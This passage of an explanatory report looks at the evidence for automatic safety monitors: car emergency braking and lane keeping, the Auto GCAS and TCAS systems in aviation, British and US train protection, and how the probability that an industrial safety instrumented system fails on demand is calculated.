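Even so, the gap is so large and consistent that these differences probably do not explain all of it. PARTS repeated the analysis with a different control crash, side-on collisions at intersections, and the reduction was again 16 per cent for warning alone and 46 per cent for warning and braking. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, measured exposure by the number of days each vehicle was insured instead of using control crashes. It found 20 per cent fewer injury crashes with a warning (2 to 34) and 56 per cent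 fewer with both functions (24 to 74).

The evidence on lane systems is much weaker. Lane departure warning alone had no statistically significant effect in any of the PARTS studies, while versions that also steered had small ones. In the November 2025 study, PARTS estimated these reductions in road-departure crashes with a moderate or worse injury:

- Warning only: 5 per cent (−1 to 9).
- Warning and lane keeping: 9 per cent (5 to 13).
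- Warning, lane keeping and lane centring: 11 per cent (5 to 16).

The intervals for steering and warning overlap, so their true effects could be nearly the same. The estimates also depend on which crashes are used as the control. In 2022, PARTS estimated that warning and lane keeping together reduced all road-departure crashes by 8 per cent (5 to 12) when the control was cars hit from behind, but by 2 per cent (−2 to 6) when it was side-on collisions at intersections. Cars leave the road most often on fast rural roads, while rear-end collisions are more common in traffic, so neither control is a good measure of how much someone drives where lane keeping would help.

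NHTSA found a larger effect on fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022. Vehicle models with lane keeping were 24 per cent less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash than models without it. The uncertainty interval runs from 2 to 42 per cent, so the benefit could be negligible or very large.

Lane keeping might also reduce crashes less than automatic braking because the danger can return after it intervenes. A stopped car is safe, but a drowsy driver can drift out of the lane again seconds after the car steers back into it. Lane keeping also needs visible lane markings, and the crash reports did not record whether the road had them.

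### Fitted is not the same as switched on

All the PARTS studies record what equipment the factory fitted, not whether it was on when the car crashed. If a monitor prevents 10 per cent of crashes when it is on, but drivers have it on only half the time, the records will show a reduction of about 5 per cent. This probably matters most for lane systems, which drivers switch off half the time, by one estimate.

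The figures therefore show what happens when carmakers fit a monitor to cars that ordinary people drive, which is what a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to require it. An engineer who wants to know how well the monitor itself works needs data from inside the car, which would show whether the car braked automatically before a crash and whether the driver overrode it.

Police reports also miss many minor collisions because drivers do not report them. If automatic braking reduces a reportable crash to a bump that neither driver reports, a study based on these reports counts the crash as prevented.

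PARTS is not wholly independent of the companies whose products it studies. According to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the partnership makes decisions only when every participant agrees, and carmakers help choose what it studies. The published results combine data from all the manufacturers, so car buyers cannot tell which systems work badly.

### Braking for nothing

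A car that brakes for no reason can cause the type of crash automatic braking is meant to prevent. Suppose a car wrongly brakes at 8 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, then releases the brakes and continues at the lower speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between the cars shrinks by 18 metres, which is more than many drivers leave on a motorway.

False braking could also distort the crash statistics by adding to the control crashes. In the invented example, suppose that automatic braking reduces striking crashes from 200 to 110 but leads other drivers to hit the car from behind 440 times instead of 400. The ratio is still 0.25, so the method still gives a 50 per cent reduction. The true reduction in striking crashes is 45 per cent, and the result does not include the 40 additional crashes.

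PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checks for this problem. Nine carmakers supplied mileage readings for 8.6 million vehicles, taken at dealers or sent by the vehicles, so the researchers could calculate crashes per mile. Cars with automatic braking were hit from behind no more often per mile than cars without it, and possibly less often. NHTSA reports an estimated 50 per cent reduction in front-to-rear crashes from automatic braking using mileage, and 48 per cent using control crashes.

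This is good evidence that false braking has not caused enough rear-end crashes to cancel out the benefit. It covers only two models from each carmaker, a small SUV and a pickup, and has no information on who drove each car. An average over millions of vehicles could also hide a serious fault in one model.

Complaints and recalls are better at revealing such faults. In 2015, Toyota recalled about 31,000 cars in the United States because their radar could register a steel plate or joint in the road as an obstacle. Mazda recalled about 35,000 cars in 2019 because of a software fault that could make them brake with nothing in the way. In 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Updates can introduce a fault in thousands of cars overnight, though they can also remove it without a visit to a garage.

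In the largest case, NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 into about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. In 2024, NHTSA widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles. Honda said that some owners might not have understood the system and its limits.

The initial figures amount to one complaint for every 6,100 cars. This doesn't measure how often the cars brake falsely, because most drivers probably never report false braking to the regulator, and some complaints may involve cars that braked for a real hazard the driver didn't notice. Investigators can use complaints to find a suspect model, but they need recordings from the cars to determine how often it brakes wrongly.

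Developers sometimes respond to false braking by disabling the monitor, as Uber did in the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In an ordinary car, a recall that corrects the braking threshold or the sensor software keeps most of the monitor's safety benefit.

### The US rule requiring automatic braking

Carmakers first fitted automatic braking voluntarily. In 2016, 20 of them promised to make it standard on nearly all new US cars by September 2022. In April 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which made it compulsory and set a higher performance standard. As issued, the rule applies to new cars and light trucks from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers.

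A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h). In the tests above 50 miles per hour, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough to avoid a collision. The car must also detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. Two further tests check for false braking. The car must not brake noticeably when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks or when it passes between two parked cars.

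NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Most new cars already had automatic braking by 2024, so the additional benefit has to come from better performance at high speed and around pedestrians, where existing systems have the most room to improve. The 49 per cent reduction in the PARTS studies does not measure this benefit, because those studies compared cars that had automatic braking with cars that did not.

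The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, supports automatic braking but objected to the requirement that cars avoid all contact at up to 62 miles per hour. It called this practically impossible with available technology and argued that cars would have to brake much earlier than drivers expect, so more of them would be hit from behind.

The second objection has a physical basis. To stop from 80 km/h without hitting an obstacle, a car must start braking about 11 metres before the last point where its driver could steer around it. A better sensor can confirm sooner that an obstacle is real, but it cannot detect whether the driver is about to change lanes. The two false-braking tests do not cover this situation, since neither has an obstacle in the car's path.

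NHTSA refused to relax the requirement in November 2024. It said the standard was achievable because one car already on sale, the 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid, had met all the requirements for avoiding other vehicles in the agency's tests. It had also given manufacturers five years to comply, after first proposing three for most requirements. The Corolla's results show that the standard is technically possible, but track tests can't measure how often the car would brake needlessly over millions of miles. In January 2025, the alliance asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule.

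## Flight records of ground and mid-air collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instead tells airliner pilots to climb or descend, and the pilots normally fly the maneuver themselves.

### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed Auto GCAS to prevent them.

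Auto GCAS continually simulates a recovery from the aircraft's present position. It relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. If the simulated path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It releases control once the aircraft will clear the ground, and the pilot can override it at any point.

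A fixed minimum altitude would not work, because the height a recovery needs varies so much. If the aircraft's speed v stays constant during the pull-up, the height lost is:

(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and n is the strength of the pull-up, which is 5 for the F-16. The formula leaves out the time to roll level and build up to 5g.

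| Speed | Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up |
|---|---|---|
| 300 knots | 30° | 260 feet |
| 650 knots | 30° | 1,230 feet |
| 650 knots | 55° | 3,790 feet |

A monitor that always pulled up at 2,000 feet would interrupt the first dive far too early and respond to the third far too late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the developers therefore based the decision on time instead of altitude.

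### Why preventing collisions ranks third

Hobbs and colleagues list specific requirements under each of the developers' three priorities, including these:

| Priority | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | Do not pull up during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Let the pilot interrupt the manoeuvre. |
| 2. Do not interfere | Do not pull up during landing. Let the pilot turn the system off or choose a lower level of protection. |
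| 3. Prevent collisions | Pull up when the simulated recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer. |

Avoiding harm comes first because a monitor meant to save an aircraft could crash it. With faulty navigation data, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A different automatic system, acting on faulty sensor data, pushed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners into fatal dives.

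Interference comes second because of pilots' experience with earlier ground warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, reported that flying into the ground was still the US Air Force's leading cause of aircraft loss after a decade of work on the problem. They blamed nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned to ignore or switch off.

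The ranking can therefore save more lives than one that puts preventing collisions first. Suppose a system prevents 98 per cent of crashes while it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they leave it on for only half their flying. It would prevent about 49 per cent of crashes overall. A less sensitive system that prevents 90 per cent and stays on all the time would prevent far more.

The trade-off is that the monitor is designed not to pull up automatically in some dangerous situations, such as when a pilot is about to hit the ground while landing or after a navigation failure.

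### The 1.5-second criterion

The developers took their 1.5-second nuisance threshold from the 1995 study of when pilots chose to pull up. The pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds, dive angles and bank angles. After each run, they rated the timing of the recovery, how aggressive it was and how anxious they had felt.

If an automatic recovery starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have acted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the developers designed Auto GCAS to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare.

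A warning cannot work this late, because a pilot who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs it at least 1.5 seconds before the last chance to recover. At that point, alert pilots are only just starting to pull up. Any earlier warning will often sound when the pilot is in full control and about to turn away. Designers of warning systems therefore have to choose between warning too late and annoying pilots, but an automatic pull-up can avoid both problems.

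The pilots in the study were watching the ground and knew they would have to recover. Other pilots may be comfortable with less time when they fly low on purpose. The F-16 therefore has a second setting with smaller buffers, which lets pilots fly lower but protects them less.

### The rescue of an unconscious pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a turn at nearly 9g, and the F-16 went into a dive. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, gives the sequence:

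| Time | Altitude | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12,320 feet | 587 knots | The instructor, in another aircraft, radios "2 recover" |
| 2 seconds later | 10,800 feet | 613 knots | The instructor calls again |
| Just under 2 seconds after that | 8,760 feet | 652 knots | Auto GCAS starts the recovery during the instructor's third call |

By the second call, the aircraft was diving at 55 degrees. The cockpit's own voice warning also sounded, first with "altitude" and then with a command to pull up. The aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

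In *Automation saves another pilot*, from the US aircraft owners' association AOPA, the pilot recalls starting the exercise and then "just waking up", at first thinking he was in bed. The instructor's warning and the voice warning were both correct, but the pilot was unconscious and no one else could act on them.

### What a count of saves can show

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports these figures and Israel's plan to fit the system to its own F-16s. The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on a page that still describes the system's June 2019 installation on the F-35 as a plan.

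Each save alone is fairly strong evidence that Auto GCAS prevented a crash. The system activates only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so few of the rescued pilots were likely to recover unaided in the remaining fraction of a second, and an unconscious pilot in a steep dive had almost no chance of doing so.

However, the number of saves does not show how often the system works when a pilot needs it. With 12 saves, the success rate would be 80 per cent if three equipped aircraft had hit the ground in similar circumstances, and 50 per cent if 12 had. The manufacturer's and the laboratory's published counts include neither such crashes nor false pull-ups.

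The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths caused by F-16s flying into the ground. Twelve saves are too few to establish a figure that high, even if there had been no failures, because a system that worked only 78 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

The flight tests provide better evidence that the manoeuvre itself is reliable. According to Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for its fighters, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the failure rate is probably below 0.2 per cent. But the tests took place under planned conditions. In ordinary service, a sensor may be faulty, or the aircraft may be in a situation where the monitor is designed not to intervene.

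Comparing ground crashes per flight hour before and after the system was installed would show its effect on the whole fleet. Comparing F-16s with and without the system over the same period would be less reliable. Asia Times reports that the newer F-16s, which have digital flight controls, received it first, so the two groups also differed in age and equipment.

Deaths in aircraft without Auto GCAS show that the danger was real. Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 in an F-16 that lacked the system. Air Force Reserve Command quotes a squadron commander who believed it could have saved them.

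The F-35 has had the system since 2019, although Asia Times reported that it had not saved any F-35As about a year after installation began. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more aircraft types.

The number of saves also shows why the developers worried so much about nuisance activations. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had Auto GCAS. Twelve saves in 12 years on 600 aircraft is about one save per 600 aircraft-years. If each F-16 made one false pull-up a year, pilots would experience about 600 of them for every save.

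### How TCAS tells pilots what to do

Airliners carry transponders, radios that report the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS uses signals from nearby transponders to estimate whether another aircraft is on a collision course. It first gives a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look out for the other aircraft. The *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air traffic management, tells crews not to manoeuvre on this advisory alone.

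If the danger grows, TCAS gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb", "descend" or "level off". These advisories usually come less than 30 seconds before a possible collision, according to 50SKYSHADES's *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*. When both aircraft have a working system, the two units coordinate their instructions, for example by directing one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS then reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its instruction.

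The standard response is to start the manoeuvre within five seconds. For a climb or descent, the crew should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute.

### How often crews follow the instruction

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check how crews responded to resolution advisories. The aircraft flew over nine million hours and received 1,256 initial advisories, about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would therefore receive one about every nine years.

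The researchers excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds, leaving 1,176. They could not assess another 144 because the radar messages omitted the vertical speed limit the crew had to observe. They judged the remaining responses by two methods. The strict method checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. The lenient method checks whether it has changed its vertical speed as much as a pilot could reasonably have managed by then.

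| Response at eight seconds | Strict method | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

A pilot can respond correctly and still miss the strict check's eight-second limit. For example, a crew in level flight may have to descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If they react in five seconds, reaching that rate at the standard acceleration of a quarter of gravity takes another 3.1 seconds, for a total of 8.1 seconds.

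An aircraft that is already climbing needs longer to comply. If it is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the crew receives an instruction to level off, a textbook response will still leave it climbing at about 650 feet per minute after eight seconds. Because the aircraft is still climbing, the strict method can count this as moving in the opposite direction. The lenient method counts the same response as correct because it allows for the five-second reaction, the standard acceleration and an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data.

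This explains most of the fall in opposite responses from 34 per cent to 1 per cent. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international air traffic controllers' federation (IFATCA), treats the 34 per cent as crews who manoeuvred the wrong way, but most of them had probably not finished slowing their climb or descent. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, from the airlines' trade association (IATA), now recommends the lenient method, partly because it removes errors from radar delays.

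Crews scored better on the strict method when they had more time. Among advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, they had followed 55 per cent correctly by the 12-second mark. But compliance with the most urgent advisories, to climb or descend, was poor under either method. It never rose above about a third, whether the researchers checked after 8, 12 or 16 seconds. In level flight, 24 of the 38 crews told to climb or descend had made no noticeable response after eight seconds, even by the lenient method.

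Some of the late figures may exaggerate the problem, because a crew that responds well can end the danger quickly. The advisories still active after 16 seconds will therefore include an unusually large share of poor responses. Onboard recordings would give more accurate timings, but airlines seldom share them.

Under the lenient method, 59 per cent of airline crews responded correctly, compared with 40 per cent of business jet crews. The study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft. In earlier EUROCONTROL figures, reported by 50SKYSHADES, crews responded wrongly in only a quarter of about 800 incidents, which shows how much the result depends on the definition of a correct response.

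Equipment was much less of a problem than crews' responses. Over 14 days, TCAS was not operating on 1.4 per cent of airline flights. On another 0.6 per cent, it was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions, usually because the crew had selected the wrong setting.

### Whether ignoring the instruction brings aircraft closer together

Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the vertical gap between aircraft at their closest approach. They included only encounters with one advisory in which the aircraft came within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The table uses the strict method and gives the number of cases in brackets:

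| Instruction | Followed | Too weak | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 643 feet (1) | 331 feet (11) | 268 feet (8) |
| Descend | 407 feet (4) | 295 feet (12) | 60 feet (2) |
| Level off from a climb | 615 feet (6) | 836 feet (3) | 872 feet (7) |

For climb and descend instructions, the average gap was largest when the crew complied. The smallest gap was 24 feet, after a crew responded too weakly to a climb instruction. There are too few cases to estimate the effect of complying precisely. Crews may also have been more willing to disregard TCAS when they could see the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely to one side.

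Many of the aircraft in the level-off results were never going to collide, so the results don't show that crews should do the opposite of what TCAS instructs. In a typical case, an aircraft is climbing fast towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS projects the climb onwards and predicts a collision, although the crew or autopilot is about to level off as planned. A crew that ignores the instruction still ends up with a large gap between the aircraft.

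Level-off instructions made up 65 per cent of the advisories, so false alarms of this kind could be common. Airlines can reduce them by having crews slow their climb or descent before reaching their assigned altitude. Crews who have often seen such conflicts resolve without action may respond less urgently to the next one, but radar data cannot show why a crew responded as it did.

### The Überlingen collision

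On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

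The TCAS instructions would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had ignored TCAS, since the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. They collided because only the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, and the rules at the time did not make it clear enough whether TCAS or the controller took priority.

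A controller's instruction can contradict an advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) describes a Boeing 737 and an ATR 72, a smaller propeller airliner, approaching head-on at 7,000 feet. A busy controller told the 737 to descend, and a few seconds later TCAS told the ATR to descend. Because TCAS coordinates its advisories to send the two aircraft in opposite vertical directions, its advisory to the 737 contradicted the controller's instruction.

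Crews now have clear instructions to follow the resolution advisory, even when it contradicts the controller, and to tell the controller as soon as possible. The software version used at Überlingen could reverse an advisory but did not do so in that situation. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, can detect that one aircraft is moving against its advisory and reverse the other aircraft's advisory.

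This gives a crew that is obeying TCAS another way to avoid a collision, but it still depends on a quick human response. In the European radar study, crews received only six reversals that lasted at least eight seconds, and they followed two of them correctly by the strict method.

### Letting the autopilot fly the instruction

Airbus developed an autopilot function that carries out TCAS resolution advisories automatically, instead of leaving the pilots to fly them, and introduced it on the A380. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

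The function gains height as well as time. Suppose an aircraft in level flight has to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and will meet the other aircraft in 25 seconds. An autopilot that starts at once, with the standard acceleration, climbs about 590 feet. A pilot who reacts after five seconds climbs about 460 feet, and one who does not respond gains no height. Most of the benefit comes from replacing missing or weak responses, since even a perfect autopilot gains only about 125 feet over a pilot who responds on time.

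There is much less evidence about how well the autopilot function works in service. Michalski and Drozdowski did not compare advisories flown by autopilots with those flown by hand, and their breakdown by aircraft type has no separate category for the A380 or the newer A350. Their finding that Airbus and Boeing crews performed similarly is therefore weak evidence of how well the function works. A useful study would compare aircraft of the same type with and without the function, and would record whether the autopilot was on when the advisory began.

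An autopilot will also follow false alarms, including instructions to level off when the aircraft was about to do so anyway. These usually cause only a short pause in a climb or descent. A needless 5g pull-up is much more disruptive, so Auto GCAS has to wait until the last second before a possible collision, while TCAS can act many seconds earlier.

Engineers have developed Auto ACAS, a mid-air counterpart of Auto GCAS for fighters, which chooses among nine escape manoeuvres. A combined version also checks for the risk of hitting the ground, because the best way to avoid another aircraft may be to dive. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a combined system can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, which two separate monitors might fail to find.

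## Reliability figures and operating records from railways and industrial plants

For decades, railways and industrial plants have used monitors that can stop the system, so they have some of the longest records of what such monitors prevent and what drawbacks they have. Railways have learned mostly from collisions and near misses. Plant engineers also calculate in advance how often a monitor will fail when needed, and can compare that figure with what happens in service.

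### From the trackside arm to the braking curve

The trackside arm on the New York City Subway works without a computer or any action by the driver, but it opens the brake line only once a train has passed the red signal. The railway therefore has to keep enough empty track beyond each signal for a train to stop. A train braking at 1.3 metres per second squared needs about 75 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 760 metres from 160 km/h. A metro can keep 75 metres clear beyond each signal, but a busy main line can rarely keep 760 metres clear beyond every one.

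British main lines relied for decades on the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal that is not green. If the driver does not press a button to acknowledge the horn, the train brakes automatically. This protects against a driver who has fainted, but not against one who presses the button out of habit and carries on. The horn is the same for a red signal as for a yellow one, which drivers meet all day.

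Britain then added the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes whether or not the driver has acknowledged a warning. A transmitter at the signal triggers the emergency brake if the train passes the signal at red. Two more transmitters on the approach check the train's speed. The first starts a timer on the train, and the brakes come on if the train reaches the second before the timer runs out. With a timer of just under a second and transmitters 18 metres apart, the limit is about 67 km/h.

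TPWS checks speed only at these points, so a train can pass the check at an acceptable speed and then accelerate. The European Train Control System addresses this by recalculating the braking curve several times a second, but it costs much more because each train needs continuous data on its position and how far it may go. TPWS was a compromise that Britain could install quickly, mainly at signals protecting junctions, where a train that runs past is most likely to hit another.

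### Britain before and after TPWS

From 1989 to 1999, at least seven collisions in Britain followed a train passing a red signal, and they killed 55 people. The worst, at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, killed 31. Regulations issued that year required railways to have the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) by the start of 2004. Britain had no fatal collisions of this kind between then and the autumn of 2024, whereas the earlier rate would have produced about 13.

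Chance cannot explain a difference that large, but TPWS was not the only change. The same regulations made operators withdraw or strengthen old carriages that crumpled easily in a crash. Railways also changed how they trained drivers and dealt with signals that drivers often missed. The inquiry into Ladbroke Grove led to a separate standards body and a new independent investigator, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which started work in 2005. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) finds that the railway has since become safer "by virtually all significant measures", including many that TPWS cannot affect.

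Counts of trains passing red signals help to separate the effect of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) from that of better driving. TPWS mostly acts after a driver has made a mistake, so it should reduce collisions more than mistakes. *Rail safety* (2025), the annual statistics from Britain's Office of Rail and Road, shows that signal overruns fell gradually from 1999 to 2013, with some fluctuations. They reached a low of 203 in the year to March 2021, when the pandemic had cut traffic, and then rose to 305 in the year to March 2025. Elsewhere the regulator reports that high-risk events stayed relatively stable while overruns increased. If better driving were the main reason for the good safety record, high-risk events should have increased too, so their stability is some evidence that TPWS works. However, overruns vary greatly in danger, and the count includes both trains that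 slide two metres past a signal and trains that miss it at full speed.

One evening in October 2024, two passenger trains collided near Talerddig in Wales, on a line equipped with ETCS, and one passenger died. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the causes included slippery rails, the approach speed of one train, and that train's sanding equipment, which should have dropped sand on the rails for grip but did not operate. Even if a monitor calculates a braking curve correctly, the brakes and rails must be able to deliver the deceleration used in the calculation.

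### Positive Train Control in the United States

Congress required Positive Train Control (PTC) in 2008, after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A NASA study based on confidential reports of close calls (2021) lists four types of accident that PTC is designed to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains entering sections where people are working, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position. An onboard computer tracks the train by satellite, receives the train's limits by radio, warns the driver when the train nears its braking curve, and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Railroads had to finish installing PTC by the end of 2020.

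The national accident rate is a poor measure of the effect of positive train control (PTC). The rate per mile travelled by trains has fallen by about 31 per cent since 2005, but it includes minor derailments in yards, where PTC does not normally operate. It has also fallen by 13 per cent since 2023, when PTC was already in place on the lines that needed it, so other improvements must account for at least part of the trend. The accidents that PTC could prevent are much rarer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them, counted about 150 over roughly half a century, or about three a year.

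Because real accidents are rare, regulators also collect records of what the monitor does. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024), railroads must report when positive train control (PTC) fails to start up before a journey, when a crew has to disable it along the way, and when it malfunctions. They must identify whether the fault was on the train, beside the track, in the radio link or in the central office. They must also report how often PTC braked a train in cases where "it is reasonable to assume an accident or incident was prevented".

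That last count needs more caution than the number of pilots saved by Auto GCAS, which acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. A heavy freight train can need more than a kilometre to stop, so PTC has to brake while the driver may still be about to. Someone at the railroad then has to judge what would have happened without PTC. The failure reports are easier to interpret. If PTC is out of action for 1 per cent of train journeys, for example, it can prevent at most about 99 per cent of the accidents it is designed to prevent, and fewer if the failures cluster on the lines or trains where those accidents are most likely.

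False interventions are also hard to avoid on freight trains, because their length, load and brake condition vary and the computer has to estimate the stopping distance without testing each train's brakes. Suppose trains of one type stop in 1,500 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 150 metres. For 99.5 per cent of them to stop in time, the monitor has to brake about 1,890 metres before the limit, and a typical train will stop almost 400 metres short. The Federal Railroad Administration (2013) found that the early software was too conservative and interfered with normal running. Its contractor developed new ways of predicting the stopping distance that reduced the disruption in simulations and field tests.

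Positive train control continued to stop or slow trains unnecessarily after railroads installed it. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study*, used fault records from four railroads to model the resulting delays. They tested the effect of three improvements: fewer human errors in operating the system, more reliable equipment on the locomotive, and a faster swap when the leading locomotive's equipment fails. Two of these do not involve the braking calculation. A railroad can therefore have an accurate monitor and still lose hours, because a train whose onboard unit has failed may have to wait for another locomotive.

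### A needless stop at Elstow

On 19 June 2026, a false intervention contributed to a collision near Elstow, south of Bedford in Britain. A passenger train from Nottingham stopped after its emergency brake came on automatically. Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train* attributes the stop to a fault in the train's AWS equipment. The signal behind the train correctly turned red, but a train from Corby passed it and hit the stationary train. The collision killed the Corby train's driver and injured more than 160 people.

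Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* (2026) reports the investigators' finding that the Corby train was accelerating when it passed the red signal at 93 km/h. Its driver braked at 122 km/h, about ten seconds before the collision, and the train was still travelling at about 80 km/h when it hit. The investigators have not yet established why it passed the signal. Vibe 107.6's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal* quotes their earlier statement that they could not yet say what indication AWS gave the driver.

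The drivers' union Aslef says that TPWS was not installed there and would have prevented the accident, according to the Morning Star. The investigators have not endorsed this, but their figures support the claim that TPWS would have prevented the accident. In its last ten seconds, the train covered about 280 metres and slowed by about 1.2 metres per second squared. Few passenger trains can accelerate faster than 1 metre per second squared, so going from 93 to 122 km/h would have taken at least another 240 metres. The stationary train was therefore at least 520 metres beyond the signal. Braking from 93 km/h at the rate the driver achieved takes about 290 metres. Even if the brakes had taken three seconds to respond, a train that braked automatically at the signal would have stopped well over 100 metres short of the stationary train.

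AWS is designed to fail safe, so a fault stops the train instead of leaving it unprotected. The result is a false intervention rather than a missed detection, which is usually preferable. But a train standing on a main line is safe only if something reliably stops the train behind it. At Elstow, the remaining protection against a collision from behind was a signal, a warning and the following train's driver.

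### Safety instrumented systems

Industrial plants also design their monitors to fail safe. A chemical reactor might have a feed valve that a spring closes whenever the air pressure or electrical signal holding it open disappears. The valve, a pressure sensor, and a logic unit that compares the sensor's reading with a limit make up a safety instrumented system. When the reactor pressure exceeds the limit, the logic unit releases the valve and cuts off the feed, which engineers call a trip.

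The safety system is separate from the equipment that controls the reactor in normal operation. If both used the same pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the ordinary controller would keep adding feed and the safety system would not stop it.

Two international standards govern these systems. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and is mainly for manufacturers, while IEC 61511 covers their use in the process industries. Both grade a system that is needed less than about once a year by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it will not work when called upon. The grades are called safety integrity levels:

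| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Demands the system may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The company chooses the level by working backwards from the risk it can accept. If a reactor would exceed its safe pressure once in ten years without a protection system, and the company will accept no more than one such event in 1,000 years, the system must fail on no more than one demand in 100.

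### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

Some failures are immediately obvious, such as a loss of air supply, which closes the valve and stops production. The calculation concerns dangerous undetected failures, such as a valve that has stuck open after months without moving. Nobody notices these until someone tests the system or it has to protect the reactor.

Let λ be the rate of these failures and T the time between tests. If the system is working just after a test, the probability that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability grows from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and a demand is equally likely to come at any time in between. The average is therefore:

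λT/2

If a monitor averages one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), its average probability of failing on demand is 0.0044, which is in safety integrity level 2. With one demand every ten years, the plant can expect about 0.00044 hazardous events a year, or one in about 2,300 years.

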